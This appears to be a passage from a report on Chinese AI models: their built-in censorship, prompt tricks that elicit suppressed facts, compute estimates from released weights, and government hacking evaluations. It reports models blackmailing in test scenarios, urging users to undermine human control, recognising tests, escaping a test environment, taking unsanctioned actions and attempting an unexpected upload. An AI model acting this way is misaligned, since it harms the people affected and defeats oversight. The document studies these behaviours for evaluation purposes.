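### R1 1776 and other retrained versions

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to remove the censorship and published the result as R1 1776. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained the model further on those prompts. R1 1776 kept R1's scores on reasoning tests and censored none of the 10,030 questions.

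Naseh and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, compare answers from Perplexity's retrained version of R1 with those the original R1 gave after the "Okay, the user is asking" trick. GPT-4.1 judged the tricked R1 more accurate 58% of the time, and o3 62.5% of the time. Both judges came from one American company, so their preferences are only a rough guide. But the result suggests that Perplexity's retraining added errors, or that R1 could already answer well once it started reasoning.

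*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that others have edited or compressed R1's weights to remove the parameters most closely tied to censorship. The altered models answered sensitive questions and kept most of their benchmark scores. The paper concludes that R1's censorship is neither a superficial layer over a neutral model nor a permanent part of the model.

Removing a model's refusals may still leave a slant. The China Media Project argues that efforts to "uncensor" DeepSeek's models miss the point, because the Party aims to guide public opinion and deleting information is only one way to do that. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies kept Chinese political positions. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency also found, in *Guided Intelligence*, that developers who build on Chinese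 models struggle to remove embedded "information guidance".

Adding censorship takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its mathematics and science scores. It also began to censor questions on other Chinese political subjects, so a company that wants to censor one subject can't easily confine the censorship to it.

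### Drawing out what the model has learned

Researchers who study dishonest AI have usually had to train a model to lie before testing ways to detect lies. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead used Chinese models, because their developers had already trained them to give false answers on subjects they sometimes answer correctly.

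The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and asked Qwen3-32B each one five times. They kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To compile a list of correct facts, they had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times and kept the facts that appeared at least three times and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed. The final list had over 1,500 facts.

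The simplest method that worked left out the chat format and had the model continue a text that described a conversation with a censored Chinese AI, criticised its answer, and ended with "Unbiased AI:". The model then wrote the reply an unbiased AI would give. Another method put 16 unrelated questions with accurate answers before the sensitive question. A third, which needs the weights, trained the model further on examples of honesty unrelated to China.

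The honesty training had its largest effect on the smaller of the two Qwen3 models in the study. Over ten attempts per question, that model mentioned 26% of the facts before the training and 73% after. The training examples did not cover the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the weights. The team also considered whether American models had supplied the facts through the training examples, but this is unlikely because examples rewritten by the censored models generally worked better.

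The two prompting methods also worked on three much larger models, R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which had all scored under 30 out of 100 for honesty. People who host a model themselves can always drop the chat format, but a developer's API may not allow it.

The models could also often recognise their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a Qwen3 model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's truth almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. No method removed all false answers. The team also chose questions that Qwen3 sometimes answered correctly, so the results are weaker evidence about subjects that a model always refuses to discuss.

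### Sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that political words can affect R1's work on nonpolitical tasks. Its researchers ran the full model themselves, to keep DeepSeek's filters from affecting the result, and asked it to write programs. Without any political context, 19% of the programs had severe security flaws. When the researchers added that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. That is a relative increase of a little over 40%, though CrowdStrike's headline figure was "up to 50%".

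R1 also declined to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. In some of these cases, it had already planned the program in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the Party's line may have led the model to associate words such as "Tibet" with something bad, and that worse code was a side effect. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code.

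Thought suppression could also be responsible. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that R1 may drop its step-by-step reasoning when part of a prompt is sensitive, and a model that reasons less writes worse code. That can't explain the Falun Gong cases in which R1 reasoned at length. A more mundane possibility is that any irrelevant detail about a customer makes R1's code somewhat worse.

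The public weights make these explanations testable. Someone could give the same programming tasks to R1 1776, and if the extra flaws disappeared, R1's political training would be the likely cause. Comparing results for Tibet with results for neutral places would show whether politics matters at all, and R1's reasoning traces would show whether it had stopped thinking. Sabotage would be the hardest explanation to rule out, because an intended flaw and an accidental one look the same in the code.

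### State direction, legal compliance or training data

Censorship in the weights could come from officials' instructions, from companies obeying a general law, or from training text that censors had already cleaned. Pan and Xu tried to distinguish these sources. If training data explained everything, the same model should censor far more in Chinese than in English. The Chinese models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap between the two groups also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, which would be odd if it existed only because the Chinese models were weaker or served customers with different tastes.

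ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's sample released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused only 10% of questions, fewer than any of the later Chinese models. But that is a single model, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the censorship.

The hidden facts in Qwen3 are the best evidence that training data doesn't fully explain its censorship. Qwen3 produced 73% of these facts after training on unrelated examples, which a model trained only on cleaned text could not have done. Qwen3's developer must have taught it, perhaps indirectly, to withhold them. Training data still has some effect. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call the slant that a model picks up from cleaned text "censorship bias".

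Legal compliance and state direction overlap in China. Pan and Xu report that the law sets broad requirements and that the regulator audits companies' models, focusing on politically sensitive questions. After a campaign by the regulator in 2025, several companies tightened their filters. The studies show that companies limit political answers under official pressure, but not that officials dictate particular answers. The weights alone can't show this either, because they don't contain the instructions given to the people who trained the model.

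Some of the effects look unplanned. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Party messages in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. A regulator would gain little from this. It looks like the spillover in the Taiwan experiment, in which a model trained to censor one subject began to censor others.

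### Who decides what is misleading

The White House instructed CAISI to look for Party narratives, and CAISI chooses the narratives and decides which answers agree with them. Its first report counted "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, while its second scored agreement with "talking points", some of which could be true. The claim that nobody died around Tiananmen Square is false, but the claim that Taiwan belongs to China is a political position, which many people in Taiwan reject. A score that combines the two measures agreement with the Party, which includes more than inaccuracy.

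Casademunt and colleagues' list of facts is easier to check, because anyone can dispute a single entry. But one American model produced the list and another checked it, so any error or slant the two models share would count as fact.

American models do well on most of these tests, partly because of how researchers built the tests. One is built from GPT-4.1 mini's own answers, so that model is almost certain to score well on it. Naseh and colleagues removed every question that an American model treated as harmful, so their set consists of questions that American models will answer. Before doing so, they tried an older public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of those prompts were harmful, so counting refusals without reading the questions can mislead.

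In Pan and Xu's test, the American models almost never refused, but between 6 and 10% of the non-Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate. The rate was 8% for both Baichuan and ChatGLM and 22% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore stands out for both its refusals and its errors, while Baichuan and ChatGLM differ from the American models mainly in how often they refuse.

American models also absorb some Chinese censorship. Ahmed and colleagues compared models' answers to the same questions in Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, and Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to Lantern, all seven models in the study, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, gave more neutral or less opinionated answers in Simplified Chinese on at least one measure. Fortune (2026) describes related research in *Nature* on how state propaganda gets into training data, and notes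 that none of it shows Beijing deliberately manipulating Western models.

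## What the files and download counts reveal

Outsiders can learn the size and design of a Chinese model and the number format of its weights from the released files, without prompting it. Download pages give a rough idea of how widely it has spread. Developers choose whether to report the computation and money used in training, and the files allow only a partial check of those figures.

### What the files show

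A release normally consists of the weights, split across many large files, and a short configuration file that software needs to assemble them into a working model. The configuration file gives the number of layers, the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and similar settings. Each block of weights comes with its dimensions and number format, so anyone can count the parameters by adding up the sizes of the blocks.

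Kimi K3 shows how this works. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers. All but one contain 896 experts, small sub-networks of which the model uses 16 for each token. In the usual design for this kind of expert, each has three grids of numbers, here 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million parameters in total. The experts together therefore hold

33 million × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters,

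nearly all of the model's 2.78 trillion. For a single token the model uses 33 million × 16 × 92, or about 49 billion, of them. The parts that work on every token, such as the attention layers that relate words to one another, add roughly 55 billion. The sum is close to the 104 billion active parameters that Moonshot reports, so this figure doesn't depend on Moonshot's word.

Moonshot stores K3's weights in a 4-bit format, so the model should take up about 1.4 terabytes, slightly less than GLM-5.2 at 16 bits, although K3 has almost four times as many parameters. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at 51.8 gibibytes in a 16-bit format and 28.8 in FP8. The FP8 version is more than half the size of the 16-bit one, which suggests that Alibaba left about a tenth of the weights at 16 bits.

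The files reveal little about the chips that trained a model. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips and on processors from an unnamed vendor, and recommends running K3 on at least 64 connected chips. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Moonshot says it chose the 4-bit format for broad hardware compatibility. None of this identifies the chips that trained K3.

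Outsiders learn most about a model's design. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot uses a form of attention that needs less computation, growing in proportion to the length of the text. The other 24 layers keep a fuller form. Two days before K3's announcement, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) had argued that leading models were settling on a similar mix. Once the configuration was public, the researchers could check that claim against K3, and the fuller form's share of about a quarter of the layers fitted it. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several of K3's components to DeepSeek, including the fuller attention and the method of spreading work evenly over the experts. Western engineers can copy such ideas too.

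American companies disclose much less about their closed models. A table in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists one trillion total and 32 billion active parameters for two Kimi models, and "Unknown" for every Claude model and for xAI's Grok 4. For this reason, researchers sometimes use Chinese models as stand-ins. When Epoch AI estimated how many users the world's newest Nvidia chips could serve, it assumed every chip was running Kimi K2.6.

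A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. On a Japanese financial exam, *JFinBench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between the scores of nine open-weight models and their total parameter counts. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Kimi K2.6 with about half the parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points more than K3 at the same size because Moonshot had trained it further.

### Estimating the training computation

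A common formula for the computation used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more.

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek (2024) reports that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

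6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Anyone can derive the 37 billion parameters active per token from the files. Using all 671 billion parameters instead would inflate the estimate of training compute 18-fold. The figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens comes from DeepSeek, and the weights don't record how many tokens were used. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text, the true compute would be twice as high, but the files would look much the same.

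The same formula gives these estimates for later models. The token counts come from Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) and, for both versions of V4, from DeepSeek (2026).

| Model | Total parameters (files) | Active parameters (files) | Training tokens (developer's word) | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
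| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Not on the model card | No direct estimate |

These figures cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They exclude later training for reasoning and tool use, which has become a larger part of training since V3.

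K3's model card omits training tokens, GPU hours and cost, so estimating its training compute requires guessing the token count. K3 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4 Flash, and about half that with K2's 15.5 trillion. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, roughly five times what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the thresholds in China's draft export rules. Moonshot also claims that K3 turned computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Evaluators can inspect the design, but they would have to train models of both designs to test that claim.

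Epoch AI estimates the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and as of 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model had an estimate above 10²⁶, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. The largest run Epoch AI knew of anywhere in July was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 25 times the largest Chinese runs.

That ceiling is uncertain. An Epoch AI list from mid-2025 put ByteDance's closed Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10²⁵, the second with low confidence. When a developer discloses too little for the formula, Epoch estimates training computation by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose computation it knows. In Epoch's tests on known cases, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method can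 therefore overstate the computation used for a model that was trained unusually efficiently.

ChinaTalk also objects that counting FLOP makes mixture-of-experts models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token look weaker than they are. Chinese developers are short of chips and favour such models. A 25-fold gap in computation is therefore compatible with the much smaller gap in ability that evaluators have measured.

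### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, the training cost $5.576 million. When R1 followed in January 2025, many people took that sum as the price of matching American AI, although it covered V3 and not the extra training that produced R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that technical commentators attributed R1's low cost to its design, its heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and engineering forced on DeepSeek by US export controls.

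Critics objected that the sum left out most of what a laboratory spends. The report acknowledges much of this, stating that the sum excludes earlier research and trial runs. The sum also omits salaries and, because it prices the chips as rentals, the cost of buying a cluster.

It is fairer to compare one final training run with another. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", as quoted in Epoch AI's list. By that comparison, DeepSeek spent several times less than Anthropic, which is a real saving but far smaller than the gap between millions and billions that made headlines. Amodei's figure is even harder for outsiders to check than DeepSeek's, because Anthropic hasn't released the weights.

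The files support part of DeepSeek's account. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 2.664 million hours of pre-training gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. An H800 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, so DeepSeek would have run its chips at roughly 17% of their theoretical peak, which is plausible. Pre-training in under half a million hours would have been physically impossible. An engineer with rented H800s could time a few training steps on V3's design to check whether a trillion tokens take the 180,000 hours that DeepSeek reports.

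But the calculation assumes the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, which evaluators can't confirm from the weights. They also can't tell from the weights how many failed runs came before, what DeepSeek paid for its chips or whether it owned more of them than it disclosed. DeepSeek's critics and admirers disagreed most about these points.

Company accounts are a better source for total spending. Epoch AI has compared the computing costs in the financial reports of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with estimates of what their final training runs cost. DeepSeek publishes no such accounts.

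### Tracing a model's parents

Training starts from random numbers, so two companies that separately train the same design end up with unrelated weights, even if they use the same text. If one company instead trains another's finished model a little further, most weights barely change, which anyone can see by subtracting one set from the other.

Configuration files often give the first hint that a model was built on a Chinese one. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, but people who inspected its configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The finding was embarrassing because Rakuten had received money from Geniac, Japan's national AI programme, which was meant to build domestic capacity. Abeja, another Japanese developer funded by Geniac, built its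 model on Alibaba's Qwen, as did the developers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model.

A company can borrow a published design and train it from scratch, so a matching configuration doesn't by itself prove that one model was built from another's weights. Moonshot borrowed DeepSeek's components for K3 but changed the dimensions and the number of experts, so K3's weights cannot simply be a retrained copy of V3's. When two models have the same shape, comparing their weights settles whether one was derived from the other.

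Tracing a model's origin from its weights is harder when the two models have different shapes, as in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts and Qwen2.5-14B isn't, so the group couldn't compare their weights number by number. Instead, it measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer and compared how that spread changed from the first layer to the last. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, which the group took as a sign of common origin. Huawei denied training Pangu on top of another company's model. It said it had developed the model on its own Ascend chips, and that some code came from open-source projects, which it had credited.

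HonestAGI's evidence was weak. Its method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per model, and models with similar designs and training recipes may produce similar curves without any copying. To be convincing, the test would need to give low correlations for many pairs of models known to be unrelated, and high ones for known parent and child models where the developers had changed the model's shape. Shared code isn't proof of copying either, since developers routinely reuse each other's software. Because the weights were public, outsiders could make the accusation and others could examine it, but this did not settle the dispute.

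### Can weights prove distillation?

American companies have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models, which means training new models on their answers. Unlike copying weights, this leaves no numerical trace, because the answers are just more training text.

DeepSeek used R1's answers to teach its distilled versions of R1 to reason. Someone comparing the files would find that the weights descend from Qwen, but no trace of R1 in them. If DeepSeek hadn't disclosed R1's part, an investigator would have had to infer it from the way the models answer.

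A model's behaviour is ambiguous evidence of how it was trained. A Chinese model may call itself ChatGPT because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or because its training data included some of the many web pages where people have pasted them. An American company could get better evidence by hiding rare, deliberately odd answers in its own model's output and then looking for them in the suspect model. Public weights would help, because the company could put millions of questions to a copy of the suspect model without alerting its developer.

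The accusers have relied on their own server records instead. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It said it identified the companies through IP addresses and other details of the requests. Nobody outside Anthropic can check those records. Even if they are accurate, they show only that the companies collected answers, not how much those answers contributed to any released model.

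Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by distilling American models. K3 had topped one of Arena's coding rankings, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Pure imitation is unlikely if K3 outperforms the models it supposedly copied, but Moonshot could still have trained it partly on American models' answers.

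Companies also routinely use distillation on their own models. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and coding and distilled them into V4, and Moonshot did the same with nine in-house teacher models for K3. American companies can also learn from Chinese models this way. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot has no server records of its model's use on other people's machines.

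### Downloads and derivative models

Download counts are the easiest public measure of how far a model has spread, and CAISI uses them in its evaluations. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI concluded that the model had not been widely adopted, even though it was then the most capable Chinese model.

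The comparison with gpt-oss is uneven because the models differ so much in size. K2 Thinking takes up nearly 600 gigabytes, so few people can run it, while the larger version of gpt-oss has about an eighth as many parameters. Size explains much less of the download gap with R1, which is also very large but received worldwide publicity.

Xinhua cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. It also repeats a claim by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that downloads of Chinese open-weight language models have passed 10 billion worldwide. That is more than the world's population, so a large share must be machines downloading the same files repeatedly.

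Hugging Face counts requests for files, not users. A company's server that fetches a small Qwen model each time it restarts can add thousands of downloads in a year, while a cloud company that downloads K3 once and rents it to ten thousand customers adds one. The count also excludes downloads from ModelScope, the Chinese alternative, and people who use a model through its developer's API. Small models therefore dominate the totals, which are weak evidence of who uses the flagship models that worry security officials.

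Derivative models, which other people make by retraining a released model or rounding its weights, are somewhat better evidence, because making one takes effort. Alibaba's models had more user-made variants in March 2026 than Google's and Meta's combined, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report cited by Xinhua. But a rounded copy that took an hour to make counts as much as a national project such as Sea-Lion, and the count depends largely on uploaders naming the parent model. Finding an undeclared parent takes the kind of file inspection that exposed Rakuten's model, which is possible only when the derivative's developer also publishes its files.

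## Chinese models tested without their weights

Counting a model's parameters or searching it for hidden knowledge requires its weights, and outsiders have lacked the weights of some important Chinese models. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. Alibaba has not published the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max, and ByteDance has generally kept its strongest models for its own services.

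### Kimi K3 before the weights

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing) and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until the weights were released. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July.

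The evaluation of Kimi K3 was much narrower than CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.2, CAISI ran nine benchmarks as well as tests with biology questions, jailbreaks and hijacked agents, and finished 22 days after the model's release. For K3, UK AISI and CAISI published results from two hacking tests. They say they ran only selected evaluations "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they do not describe.

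The missing weights may have played a part, but neither institute has said so. If the institutes tested K3 through Moonshot's servers, Moonshot would have received every secret task they ran, which would be a good reason to hold most of them back. They did use some, since they describe their benchmarks as a mix of public and private. Moonshot was also short of computing capacity, as Krywko reports, and a single run of the institutes' longer test can use 100 million tokens. Or a week may have been too short for more testing.

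The best evidence that the weights mattered is AISI's post about its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, published shortly before the joint assessment. Those tests included 70 short hacking tasks, none of which appear in the K3 results. AISI wrote that it intended to test K3 "on this same basis" once Moonshot had released the weights.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
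| ExploitBench, average score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks with a full exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but it did not reach the last stage of any of the 41 tasks, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average of the leading American models as 76.2%. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, finished two weeks earlier, the best American score was Mythos Preview's 57%. The American models in the K3 comparison were probably newer, so part of K3's gap reflects how fast the leading models were improving.

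In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation is easier than a real network because nobody defends it, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its builders put in a path for the attacker to find. TechInformed adds that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 of 32 is therefore probably less than half of the work.

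### How uncertain the K3 result is

CAISI placed K3 on its scale of hacking ability using only ExploitBench. It placed every other model using more tasks, which covered more kinds of hacking, and K3's error bar is the widest.

ExploitBench has 41 tasks. If each counted only as a pass or a fail, chance alone could move a score of 32% by roughly 14 points in either direction. Partial credit makes the real margin smaller. The 44-point gap to the American models is far outside that margin, but K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is not, so ExploitBench by itself is only modest evidence that K3 is the better hacker. K3's six-step lead on The Last Ones adds some support.

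The score of zero also does not rule out some ability to build full exploits. A model that could build one on 7% of such tasks would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. Similarly, one complete attack in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

ExploitBench measures only one skill, turning a known flaw in one piece of software into an attack. AISI's estimates of GLM-5.2's lag differed by almost three months between short exercises and whole networks, and K3's abilities could be just as uneven. K3 may be better or worse at breaking into websites or working out what a program does without its source code, but the assessment gives no results for either.

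The institutes tested the American models with their operators' filters switched off, so the comparison would have been unfair to K3 if Moonshot had a filter running on it. Such a filter is unlikely to have mattered much, because the institutes found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 does well on general benchmarks and poorly at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Fable's public answers would learn little about them. That is possible, but the scores would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training K3 to hack.

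### After Moonshot released the weights

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as promised, under its own licence. According to TechInformed, some companies that rent out access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but internal use is exempt. Private tests on an institute's own machines seem to count as internal use. Evaluators who can't run the 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves have to rely on the hosts that Moonshot's terms allow.

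The fuller government test had not appeared four months later. The joint assessment's page, which the institutes updated on 12 August, still describes the results as preliminary and bases K3's overall score on ExploitBench. On 25 November, UK AISI's blog listed no evaluation of K3 after the joint one. By then, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to AP.

UK AISI may have tested K3 further without publishing the results, or it may have prioritised other work. Over the same months, it disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it then reported on changes to the security of its test environments. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of one of the institute's test environments, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Public weights allow a government to evaluate a model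 thoroughly but do not ensure that it will.

Private researchers did use the weights. Agarwal got very different results from Moonshot's filtered service and from a copy of the official weights at Together, a cloud company:

| Test | Moonshot's service | Official weights at Together |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless questions worded to sound dangerous | 70% | 4% |
| Refuses unsafe questions | 98% | 86.5% |
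| Resorts to blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22 to 26% |
| Tries to persuade users to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |

Agarwal attributes the refusals in the first column to Moonshot's filter, because most of the harmless questions got an empty reply. A tester with only the API would have reported that K3 refuses most harmless questions of this kind, when the model itself refuses hardly any. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because the copy at Together also ran without reasoning. A third run, with reasoning on and no filter, would separate the effect of the filter from that of reasoning, and anyone can still do it because the weights are public.

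### Qwen4-Max

Nobody outside Alibaba can make that comparison for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba launched the model on 16 November 2026, after a five-day preview, and sells it through its API and apps. TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators, notes that Alibaba had published neither a technical report nor a model card, the short document that normally accompanies a release. Alibaba says the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active for each token. Outsiders cannot check these figures by counting parameters, as they could for Kimi K3.

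So do most of the test scores. The launch charts compare Qwen4-Max with its predecessor and with three rivals:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 75.7 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 69.3 | 27.9 | 38.9 | 28.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 43.4 | 67.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.2 | Not given | 56.1 | 52.5 |
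| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.2 | 43.4 | 59.6 | 65.0 |

Alibaba's published results put Qwen4-Max well behind Opus 5.5 on two of the four tests, which makes them more believable than if it had led on all four. But Alibaba ran the tests itself, at the model's highest reasoning setting, and Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, notes that no one had independently confirmed the scores. Qwen4-Max's lead on DeepSWE is also small, at half a point over GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.2 points over K3.1 Pro.

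Alibaba says that Qwen4-Max came sixth on Code Arena, a public coding leaderboard. On 27 November, eleven days after the launch, Tom's Hardware named Kimi K3.1 Pro as the highest-scoring Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, with 47 points. This means Artificial Analysis either had not yet scored Qwen4-Max or had given it no more than 47.

Further testing is affordable. At Alibaba's rates of $1.50 per million tokens of new input, 7.5 cents for repeated input and $4.50 for output, an agent that wrote 200,000 tokens, read a million and reread 19 million would cost about $3.80. But evaluators with secret tasks have to send them to Alibaba. No other company has the weights, so they can't use a neutral host that promises to delete the tasks. Alibaba lets customers choose a data-centre region, including one in Virginia, but it runs the service in all of them.

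The API also limits what evaluators can see of a model's reasoning. When a conversation runs over several turns, it returns an encrypted block of reasoning that the customer must send back unchanged. Qiu and colleagues relied on readable reasoning in their study of R1's censorship. Agarwal read 100 of K3's transcripts by hand and found that in every one the model had written that the scenario was a test. In 53 of them it named Anthropic, whose researchers had designed the kind of scenario he was using. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real customer, and an evaluator who can't read its reasoning is less likely to notice that it has recognised the test.

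Alibaba also says it kept training data about defending computer systems, removed data meant to build attack skills, and trained Qwen4-Max further to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A tester with an API key could confirm that the model does badly at cyberattacks. That result would fit Alibaba's account, but it could also come from the model refusing requests or from a filter on the server.

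With the weights, a tester could retrain the model on attack material and see how quickly the skill returned. UK AISI reported a similar experiment on open-weight protein models in October 2026. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked and did little other damage, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training. Alibaba does not offer this kind of tuning for Qwen4-Max in any region, so neither evaluators nor attackers can retrain the model this way. The closed release therefore helps prevent misuse, as long as nobody steals the weights.

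Running their own copy of a model also lets evaluators watch its network traffic for unexpected connections. Stan reports a case from October in which Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. This check wouldn't reveal anything unusual with Qwen4-Max, because everything a customer gives that model goes to Alibaba's servers in ordinary use.

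Alibaba has promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon", without giving names, sizes or a date. Evaluators could test them for traits shared by the whole family, such as which subjects they censor. But they couldn't safely assume that the flagship behaves the same way, given how differently DeepSeek's V3.2 and its Speciale variant handled harmful requests.

### ByteDance and the earlier closed Qwen models

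Stan presents the closed release as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. TecAdmin describes it as a continuation, because Alibaba offered earlier Max models such as Qwen3-Max only through its API. Both are partly right, since Alibaba promised to publish Qwen3.8 and then kept its successor closed.

Outsiders tested the earlier closed models without access to their weights. For example, Epoch AI scored a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, Lingua Sinica jailbroke the Qwen-3-Max chatbot, and other testers asked Qwen3 Max about Taiwan through a reseller. These tests show how the service behaves, which is what customers need to know, but they give little evidence of how much of that behaviour Alibaba trained into the model.

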